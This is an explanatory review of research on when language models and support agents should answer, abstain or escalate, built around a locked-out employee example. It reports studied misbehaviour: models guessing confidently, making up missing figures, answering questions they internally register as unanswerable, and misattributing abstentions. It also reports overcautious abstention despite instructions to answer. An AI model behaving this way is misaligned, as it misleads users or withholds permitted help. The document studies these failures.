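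A stronger model is the substitute that sounds most like a technician. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) tested a cascade, in which a small model passes hard cases to a larger one. The small model had 1.5 billion parameters and the large one had 7 billion. Both attempted 257 short programming tasks, and automatic tests checked whether each program worked.

The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the large one 80.9%. Of the small model's 97 failures, the large model solved 54 and failed on the other 43. Even a system that escalated exactly those 97 tasks to the large model would therefore have solved only 83.3% of all tasks.

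In practice, the cascade has to predict which attempts are failing. Shaikh's system estimated the small model's chance of success as it wrote, and escalated the task as soon as the estimate fell below a threshold. With a 50% threshold, it escalated 37% of tasks, on average less than a third of the way through the small model's attempt, and solved 74.7% of all tasks. In total, it generated about as much text as the small model working alone. Waiting for the small model to finish before deciding whether to escalate took about 40% more text for the same accuracy.

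A cascade like this one catches a mistake only when the small model is uncertain about its answer. In a simulation, Shaikh made 30% of the failing cases look like successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system escalated 37% of the time instead of 47%, even though it needed more help.

Shaikh's rule for the final decision is to escalate when confidence is below q − γ/L, where q is the chance that the stronger model is right, γ is the penalty for calling it and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. The same adjustment lowered the daytime threshold for a technician who was right 95% of the time. Calling another model takes seconds, so a support agent should do it readily. But the stronger model's answer must also pass the user's threshold, so the agent must still be able to abstain after asking for help. At 80.9%, the answer would pass for the account page at night but fail for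 the reset, which needs 92.5%.

### Does a second model make different mistakes?

The large model's 80.9% average also overstates how well it does on tasks the small model failed, where it was right only 55.7% of the time. If their failures had been unrelated, both would have failed on about 18 tasks instead of 43. Shaikh's two models come from the same family, so one might hope that a model from another company would do better.

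The evidence for that hope is weak. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they have the same developer or base architecture, and also when they are more accurate. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how closely the failures of 15 models tracked each other, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always fail together. On a mix of standard benchmarks, the average was 0.53 for models from the same family and only slightly lower, at 0.46, for models from different families.

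*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two replies was better. The errors of leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.07 for pairs of a leading model and an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download. But the leading models were more accurate, so a company that picks a second model for its independence may get one that makes more mistakes.

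Models that fail on the same questions often give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, at 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not reliably identify the correct answer. Chen met the same problem when he asked GPT-5-mini to read each question and choose the best model to answer it. It chose the model with the best overall record every time, so the results were no better than using that model alone.

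Chen also found that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems, which left no right answer to pick. That figure is based on only 17 problems.

People make more varied mistakes than AI models do, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The human figure comes from forecasters, not from technicians and support agents, but the gap suggests that two people are more likely to catch each other's mistakes than two models are.

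A second model is also a poor source of the missing corrections when it shares the agent's errors. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time, and a second model agrees with every right answer and half of the wrong ones. A company that counted every agreement as a correct answer would estimate the agent's accuracy at 85%. If it escalated cases only when estimated accuracy was below 75%, it would let the agent answer cases that it should have escalated.

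Even if a second model's errors were more independent of the first's, it couldn't determine from the same conversation whether the company had reissued the employee's laptop. Giving the agent permission to look that up may help her more than giving it a stronger model to consult.

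## Can a language model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

An answer threshold only helps if the agent's confidence is related to its accuracy. A language model produces text without a confidence level, so engineers have four common methods for getting one.

The method that needs the least computation uses token probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. *CalibraRL* (2026), a training method for systems that answer from documents, uses the average probability of an answer's tokens as its confidence. However, this average partly measures how predictable the wording was. "Check your account page" and "Your key should be under your account" give the same advice, but the model divides probability between them, which can lower the confidence score of each.

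Another method is to count how often repeated answers to a question agree, as Saketos and colleagues did. If the answers are free text, the software first has to group those that mean the same thing. Generating repeated answers takes many times more computation than generating one, and the method can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

Engineers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, either with its answer or in a separate step afterwards. According to *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, earlier tests found that these percentages were often too high. They also don't always refer to the answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) instructed fourteen models to report a confidence of 0 whenever they gave no answer, and the typical model did so for about a third of its abstentions. When two of the Claude models didn't,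 they mostly reported figures such as 0.95, which probably expressed confidence in the decision to abstain. A company that counted such abstentions as confident wrong answers would misjudge its agent's calibration.

Engineers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a question) and predicts whether the answer will be right. A probe needs example answers labelled right or wrong. It also needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model from a provider usually lacks.

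### Why calibration is not enough

Engineers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more answers. Here is an example with 100 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points |
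| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points |

The ECE is (50 × 10 + 30 × 10 + 20 × 0) / 100, or 8 points, which researchers usually write as 0.08.

An agent can have a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 and still be unable to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose agents A and B each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Agent A gives every answer 70% confidence. Agent B gives 50 answers 96% confidence, of which 48 are right, and the other 50 44% confidence, of which 22 are right. Both agents have an ECE of 0, but only B's confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

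Now suppose each answer is a suggestion to reset a laptop at night, which should be made only with at least 92.5% confidence. Agent A never suggests it, so every employee waits and loses 45 minutes. Agent B suggests it to 50 of the 100 employees. The reset works for 48 of them, and the other two lose 600 minutes each. The remaining 50 employees wait and lose 45 minutes each, so the average loss across all 100 is 34.5 minutes.

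The usual measure of this ability is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Agent A scores 0.5 and agent B scores 0.81.

*Scaling with Confidence* (2026) describes a model that answered 97.7% of 88 answerable questions correctly. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.014, but its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.689. It abstained on just 25% of 158 questions about things the test's designers had invented. A model that is nearly always right can achieve a low ECE by being confident about everything.

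Overconfidence is the easier fault to fix. If answers given with 90% confidence turn out to be right 60% of the time, the company can have the agent report 60% instead. This rescaling doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so it can't improve the AUROC.

### Does confidence decide when a model abstains?

A good confidence level doesn't help if the model ignores it when deciding whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first had GPT-4o answer 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to abstain. It got 63.7% right. They recorded the probability it gave to each answer it chose and rescaled these probabilities using a separate set of questions.

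They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and warned that some might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and abstained on 56.6%. Its first-round confidence predicted these abstentions about ten times as strongly as alternatives such as the question's difficulty, its wording and how easily software could find related facts. At 77% confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain, although nobody had told it what threshold to use. This 77% threshold is close to the 75% calculated earlier for an ordinary fix by day, but far too cautious for the same fix at night.

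GPT-4o was not good at choosing which questions to decline. Its accuracy on the questions it still answered rose only to 69.1%. If its answers had otherwise stayed the same, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined.

Something else could have driven both confidence and abstention, so the researchers also changed confidence directly. They used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, because they needed access to the model's activations. They subtracted its average activations on 25 low-confidence questions from its average on 25 high-confidence ones, then added the difference to its activations, or subtracted it, while it worked through 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these questions without intervention, on 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. About two thirds of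 the effect came from shifts in confidence, and about a quarter came from a change in how readily the model abstained at a given confidence.

This is good evidence that confidence helps cause abstention. But Kumaran and colleagues picked the 50 questions partly by the probability Gemma assigned to abstaining, so the push may also have made Gemma more likely to abstain regardless of its confidence.

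In this experiment, however, Gemma's confidence was a weak guide to whether its answers were right. When the push raised the share of questions it answered from 33.5% to 93%, accuracy on those questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the questions it had been declining were not much harder for it. A probe of its activations predicted right answers with an AUROC of 0.59, no better than its token probabilities at 0.62. In all four models tested, stated confidence also helped to predict abstention, even though it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model can therefore act consistently on its confidence and still decline questions it would have answered correctly.

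### Questions that call for abstention

Some questions have no good answer, however much the model has learned. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected more than 35,000 of them from 20 datasets, along with answerable ones for comparison. They sorted them into six types:

- nobody knows the answer;
- the question rests on a false premise;
- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
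- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the background lacks a necessary detail;
- the user's intention is unclear.

The locked-out employee's question doesn't say whether the company reissued her laptop, a detail the agent needs and has no record of. If she asked when tonight's technician would call, her question would rest on a false premise, because no technician will call tonight.

The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and versions of Llama 3.1 with up to 405 billion parameters. The rate at which models correctly declined to answer ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on medical cases with missing details. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones.

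Reasoning models, trained to work through a problem in writing before answering, did worse. Two of them abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they came from. When maths problems lacked a necessary figure, they often made one up, and their final answers left out doubts that had appeared in their reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards correct answers to solvable problems. Abstention fell after this training in one family of models whose developers had released a copy after each training stage.

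Reasoning models may detect that a question is unanswerable and answer it anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained probes on five small reasoning models in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. Most of the probes could distinguish answerable maths problems from unanswerable ones with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning, but the models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems in the main test. This internal signal is much clearer than the one in Gemma, perhaps because a missing figure, unlike a false memory, can be detected from the question alone.

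*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) later found the same pattern when it compared open-weight reasoning models from several families with 83 people. Every model was worse than the people at abstaining when a task was underspecified. The models usually noticed missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, but kept reasoning anyway.

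*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested instructions for robots, found that GPT 5.4 abstained less as its reasoning effort increased. Leading models declined 41.3% of instructions that mentioned an object that wasn't there, but only 2.6% of those that could have referred to more than one object. A support agent with the same weakness might give an employee with two laptops the key to the wrong one.

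### Where the models of 2026 stand

Some of the newest models readily decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, and counts how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. In its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it did not answer correctly. On an earlier, somewhat easier version of the test, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis (2025) reported was 28%.

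Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but it was not the most cautious model. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, was 46, so it got about 22% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon's scores imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declined or only partly answered the rest.

Whether Fable's or Carbon's record is better for the user depends on how much harm a mistake does. Using the earlier figures for time lost at night, and counting partial answers as unanswered, an employee would lose about 18 minutes per question on ordinary fixes with Fable and about 19 with Carbon. If a wrong fix erased her files, she would lose about 137 minutes per question with Fable and about 45 with Carbon.

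A model that abstains often may still be unable to tell when it should. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each with an option to abstain. When the right answer was listed, abstention rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. When the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one, so that the models should always have abstained, the rate rose by only 5 percentage points on average and by 11 at most. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientists reviewed them, so a few of the "wrong" options may be defensible.

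The results look better where an agent can investigate. In *EarthRecord* (2026), agents answer questions about changes in land use from four decades of satellite images. On questions that needed a map, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 58.5% of attempts and was right in 98.0% of the rest. GPT-6 Sol abstained in 8.1% and was right in 77.9% of the rest. Out of 100 attempts, Astra would give about 41 right answers and one wrong one, while Sol would give about 72 right and 20 wrong.

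Astra sometimes abstained too early. When it abstained on questions about recognising what an image showed, it had usually made only two or three tool calls and in most cases hadn't opened an image. It declined 25 of these questions on every attempt, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 12 of those right every time. A support agent could likewise say it doesn't know before it has opened the document with the answer.

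### Abstaining because the option is there

The list of choices can itself make a model abstain. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models true-or-false logic questions that all had a definite answer. When they added "Unknown" as a third choice, the models picked it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. Adding "Unknown" made little difference on questions that already had four options.

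To separate this effect from real uncertainty, the researchers first replaced "Unknown" with random words such as "Cerulean". The models chose those words almost as often, and one described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". This shows that an extra option is enough to make the models abstain, but they could still have been unsure.

When the models later had to answer the questions on which they had abstained, they got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. A separate classifier judged that the models' written reasoning had reached the correct answer in 40.6% of these abstentions.

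An accuracy of 66% still leaves plenty of doubt. For an ordinary fix, an agent that is 66% likely to be right should abstain by day, when the threshold is 75%, and answer at night, when the threshold is 25%. The abstentions that Ling and colleagues found were a fault mainly because the extra option triggered them, however serious a mistake would have been.

The models also misleadingly attributed at least 94.6% of these abstentions to the question being unanswerable. So when an agent tells the employee that her problem "can't be determined", the problem may still have an answer.

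The effect was weaker in larger models from the Gemma family, and all the models abstained much more often when a question really had no definite answer. Even so, adding or removing a handover button could change how often an agent answers, even if its threshold stays the same. A company that tests its agent with the button shouldn't assume the results will hold at night without it.

### Company documents and multi-step tasks

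No published test seems to measure calibration on a real helpdesk's questions. The closest is *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (Lee, Sung and colleagues, 2026), which used public technical documents, statutes and encyclopedia articles in place of a company's files. Four small open-weight models answered questions from memory, in most cases after further training on the documents. Confidence based on token probabilities was extremely poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.48 to 0.72. Its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.65 to 0.81.

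When the models could search the documents, they were right 73% to 85% of the time. Using confidence to choose between memory and documents was worse than always using the documents. For an agent with good documents, whether the search found the right passage probably matters more than the model's confidence. On the technical collection, the search left that passage out of its top four results for about 15% of questions.

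Every question in that test had an answer in the documents, but support questions often don't. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Giving the models a search tool raised average accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered correct abstention on the other half from 54.7% to 47.7%. The models abstained least often on questions with missing details, at 22.0% with search. They abstained correctly more often when the search results included evidence that the question had no answer. A company might therefore help its agent by listing what the company can't provide, such as recovery keys for laptops never enrolled in its backup system.

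Outdated documents are harder to handle because the agent finds a passage that answers the question. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found that instructions to abstain were unreliable in small models that had retrieved misleading passages. In AbstentionBench, models that answered more questions about current facts correctly were worse at abstaining when the facts had changed since their training. Neither study tested old company policies, but an agent reading last year's page about recovery keys would have little reason to doubt it, so the date on the page may be a better warning than the agent's confidence.

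Agents that carry out multi-step tasks have been badly overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. Another copy of the same model reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
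| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Rescaling brought the ECE for GPT-5.2-Codex down to 0.01, but its AUROC was only 0.58. Like agent A's, its rescaled estimates would be well calibrated but would barely separate its successes from its failures. Estimates made before the work began separated them slightly better, although the difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that finished work looks plausible and so raises the reviewer's confidence. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

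Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable either. Before starting, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. All three models now have successors, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents overstated their chances of success, but the paper describes their confidence as useful for ranking the tasks. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that calibration depended on the type of tool an agent used. An agent may therefore be well calibrated when it looks up a key but poorly calibrated when it searches the company's help pages.

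General tests are better at predicting what kinds of mistakes to expect than how large they will be. A support agent will probably be too confident about long tasks and too ready to answer when a detail is missing. But *EARS* (2026) points out that benchmarks made by altering answerable questions may not reflect real requests, or the limits that make a request impossible for a particular system. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* describes earlier work which found that a model's raw confidence can become unreliable when the subject changes.

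A company therefore has to check its agent on the company's own questions, separately for each kind of task. If 70 of 100 checked answers are right, the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 61% to 79%. That is precise enough for an ordinary fix at night, which needs only 25% accuracy. A reset needs 92.5%, and measuring accuracy at that level to within 2.5 points takes more than 400 checked answers.

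## Can a model be told or trained to change how readily it abstains?

When its technicians go home, a company could instruct its agent to answer only above a new confidence threshold, or train the agent beforehand to follow whatever threshold it is given. Either approach has to counteract the tendency to guess that language models acquire in training.

Part of the habit of guessing comes from the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showed that some errors are unavoidable at this stage even if the training text contains no mistakes. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has seen it once or never can only guess. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. A company's rules on recovery keys are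 even less likely to appear in that data.

Later training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns none. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to guessing on a multiple-choice exam instead of leaving a blank. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave only partial credit. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by these scores, so they tend to choose versions that guess.

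A model's accuracy score doesn't show how often it answers wrongly instead of abstaining. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked two OpenAI models 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, had the higher accuracy, with 20.6% right against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest. When the instructions told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, with 21.8% right against 20.2%.

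### Confidence targets

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 is to tell the model how much a mistake matters. The instructions give a confidence target t, which is an answer threshold stated to the model, and explain the scoring. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model with a probability p of being right should then answer when

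p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t turns the left side into p − t, so answering raises the expected score exactly when p is higher than t. For a target of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) For a target of 25%, it is 0.25/0.75, or a third of a point.

Those happen to be the locked-out employee's thresholds for an ordinary fix by day and at night. At night, a right answer saves her 45 minutes compared with abstaining, and a wrong one takes her 15 minutes longer. The penalty is the ratio of the two, 15/45, or a third.

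| Situation | Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Day, ordinary fix | 75% | 3 |
| Night, ordinary fix | 25% | 1/3 |
| Night, wrong fix erases files | 92.5% | 12.3 |

In their 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. The threshold is the same, but they consider this wording easier to understand. They argue that without a stated target, each model has to strike some balance between answering and abstaining, and no balance suits every use. With a stated target, one model could be the best choice for every use, provided it follows the target.

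### What models do when they hear the costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used records of real decisions to test how models weigh mistakes against escalation. The models had to predict whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films someone would rate higher. The researchers added a fifth set of questions, about moral dilemmas, as a further check. They tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families.

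Each test had two turns. In the first, the model made a prediction and gave a one-sentence reason. In the second, it was shown that prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. A model might escalate because it has low confidence in its answer or because it has a low tolerance for risk, so the researchers supplied the accuracy themselves, for example by telling the model that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

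| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A model with a threshold over 100% would probably escalate more often than not even if it were certain to be right. Neither size nor family predicts the threshold, since the two GPT-5 models are 38 points apart. A company that replaces its agent's model with a newer one may therefore unintentionally change how often the agent escalates.

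None of the eight thresholds is close to the 25% that suits an ordinary fix at night. With the two most permissive, an assistant would suggest the reset far too readily. But these thresholds come from a test in which a person could always take the case, and they might be different if nobody could.

The researchers also removed the accuracy figure and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. Comparing these estimates with the models' true accuracy produced the earlier finding of overconfidence in about two thirds of cases. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. Its estimate was 38 points too low on one kind of loan decision and 27 points too high on one kind of Wikipedia comment. Confidence also didn't predict how readily a model escalated. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate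 of its own accuracy, at 97%, but still escalated more readily than almost any other model.

Next, they told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating. This matches the employee's daytime case, where a wrong answer loses 60 minutes and escalating takes 15. The right policy is to escalate when the chance of answering correctly is below 75%. The table shows how often each model followed this policy.

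| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless it could also reason about them. Reasoning without the costs made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, and the two effects cancelled out. Even with the best combination, and with the accuracy stated in the prompt, Qwen chose wrongly 13% of the time.

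Fine-tuning removed nearly all of these errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that copy the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result is above 1. At 70% accuracy and a ratio of 4, 0.3 × 4 is 1.2, so the model should escalate. The trained model made a single mistake, where the two costs were exactly equal, and its reported score was 100%. It did just as well on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

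When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the score fell to about 84%, because the model made up a figure and used it in the calculation. A support agent would usually be in this position, since it isn't given the probability that its answer is right. The training taught the model to use a probability but not to estimate one. It also covered only cost ratios from 2 to 50, which correspond to thresholds from 50% to 98%. The ratio for an ordinary fix at night is 60/45, or about 1.3, which is below that range.

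### Do models follow a stated target?

The leading models of late 2025 only partly followed the target on questions where they had to judge their own accuracy. Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the same 4,326 factual questions with targets of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. All four abstained more as the target rose, but at 75% and 90% they still gave so many wrong answers that each would have scored higher by declining every question.

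Having GPT-5 answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed raised its score at the 50% target from 0.18 to 0.30.

Low confidence thresholds matter more to an agent working alone at night, and models given one can err by abstaining too often. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that when Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer whenever it was at least 10% confident, it still abstained on 47% of questions. An agent that behaved this way would keep withholding ordinary fixes after its company had told it to offer them.

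Moon's own experiments test whether a model that abstains more is applying the target or only reacting to the mention of abstaining. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 factual questions. Some prompts stated only the scoring rule, and others added a line telling the model to reply with just an answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

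| Stated target | Rule alone | Rule plus the "I abstain" line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

The extra line more than quadrupled abstention at the 75% target, but raising the target from 50% to 90% made no useful difference in either column. A company that tried only one target would see abstention jump and might conclude that its agent was following the target. Ling and colleagues similarly found that adding an "Unknown" option makes models abstain.

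Moon also compared each model's decisions on the same question across five targets. A model that declines at a 50% target should also decline at 90%, unless the target itself changes the model's confidence. On average, the models declined at a lower target but answered at a higher one on 13.5% of questions, and one model did so on 40%.

To test whether the models simply didn't know how likely they were to be right, Moon showed them their own answers, stated a probability that each was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The average score was 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means switching exactly where the rule requires. Two 14-billion-parameter models scored much higher, at 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers again, raising the target from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rate by only about three points. A model that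 can apply the rule when given a probability may still not apply it when it has to estimate the probability itself.

Applying the threshold outside the model worked better. Moon's software asked the model whether its answer was true, used labelled questions to convert the reply into a realistic probability, and withheld any answer below the target. At targets of 50%, 75% and 90%, it let through 46%, 17% and 4% of answers, of which 71%, 82% and 89% were right. But when Moon fitted the conversion on general trivia and used it on questions about more obscure subjects, the results at the 75% target were worse than declining every question, so a company would have to fit it on its own helpdesk's questions.

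A company that can't retrain a model may get better results from fuller instructions. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined a request for the model's confidence, a statement of rewards and penalties, and five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. In the main test, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned 0.4. If p is the probability that an answer is right, answering has the higher expected score when p − (1 − p) is more than 0.4, which means p must be above 70%.

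After each abstention, Zong and colleagues made the model guess anyway, which showed whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one. They scored how well the model chose when to abstain by adding the share of wrong answers that it withheld to the share of right answers that it gave and subtracting 1, so that random abstention scores 0. Across three models, I-CALM's score was on average 28.7% higher than that of the strongest alternative that answered the same number of questions.

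GPT-5 mini was the exception. Keeping only its answers with the highest stated confidence scored 0.482, against 0.444 for I-CALM. With I-CALM, it answered 56.4% of the questions and got 64.5% of those right, or about 0.34 points per question under the announced payoffs. Always abstaining would have earned 0.40. With only an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, it answered 29.0% of the questions and got 78.0% of those right, which would have earned about 0.45. The same instruction made Llama 3 8B, an older and smaller model, abstain on 99.8% of questions. An instruction that works on one model therefore needs to be tested again on any other.

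Zong and colleagues found that the reward for abstaining influenced abstention more than any other part of the prompt. That seems to conflict with Moon's results, where the target was the reward for abstaining and raising it hardly mattered. Moon suggests that models respond much more to whether abstaining earns a reward than to the size of the reward. If so, an instruction can make a model cautious, but it can't set the level of caution that a particular fix needs.

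### Rewarding honest confidence

Training offers finer control, in principle. Researchers first fine-tuned models on examples of declining questions beyond the models' knowledge. Later, researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. In TruthRL, one such method, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. He, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that a fixed penalty also fixes the confidence threshold for answering, here at 50%. A company that wanted different thresholds for day and night, and for the account page and the reset, would need to train several models.

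Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, or RLCR, instead trains a model to state its confidence along with its answer. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, the reward is

y − (c − y)²

The squared term is the Brier score. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. If its stated confidence is 90%, its reward is 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, averaging −0.27. If its stated confidence is 30%, its reward is 0.51 when right and −0.09 when wrong, averaging 0.09. A stated confidence of 30% gives the highest average, and an answer more likely to be right raises it further.

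Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, reached the same formula in a different way. They first put a random confidence target in each prompt and used the 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t) scoring as the reward, but the model abstained about equally often whatever the target was, and too often even when the target was 0.

They then had the model state its confidence, had software withhold answers whose confidence fell below a target, and averaged the reward over all targets from 0 to 1. When every target is equally likely, this average equals the formula above. The model isn't given the target, so a company can change it at closing time without retraining the model or altering the prompt.

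Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, only on maths problems. They tested it on 100 very hard maths problems from BeyondAIME and on short factual questions. The calibration error below is a smoothed version of the ECE.

| Test and training | Right | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, before training | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Maths, rewarded for right answers only | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
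| Maths, rewarded for honest confidence | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Facts, before training | 6.2% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Facts, rewarded for honest confidence | 5.8% | 0.46 | 0.70 |

In maths, the model became much better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, without losing accuracy. GPT-5 was right far more often (68.0%), but its AUROC, which measures this separation, was only 0.71.

Wu and colleagues say the improvement on factual questions proves that calibration is a skill that carries over to new subjects. The AUROC partly supports this claim. But the model was right only 6% of the time, so a calibration error of 0.46 means its stated confidence still averaged about 50%. Helpdesk questions are mostly factual, so a company using such a model would first have to rescale the model's confidence on local questions.

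The same study also measured confidence with a critic, an extra network that some forms of reinforcement learning train to predict the reward while the model is writing. The critic's predictions had the lowest calibration error on the maths problems, at 0.06, but they carried over less well than stated confidence to the factual questions, where their error was the higher of the two, at 0.67.

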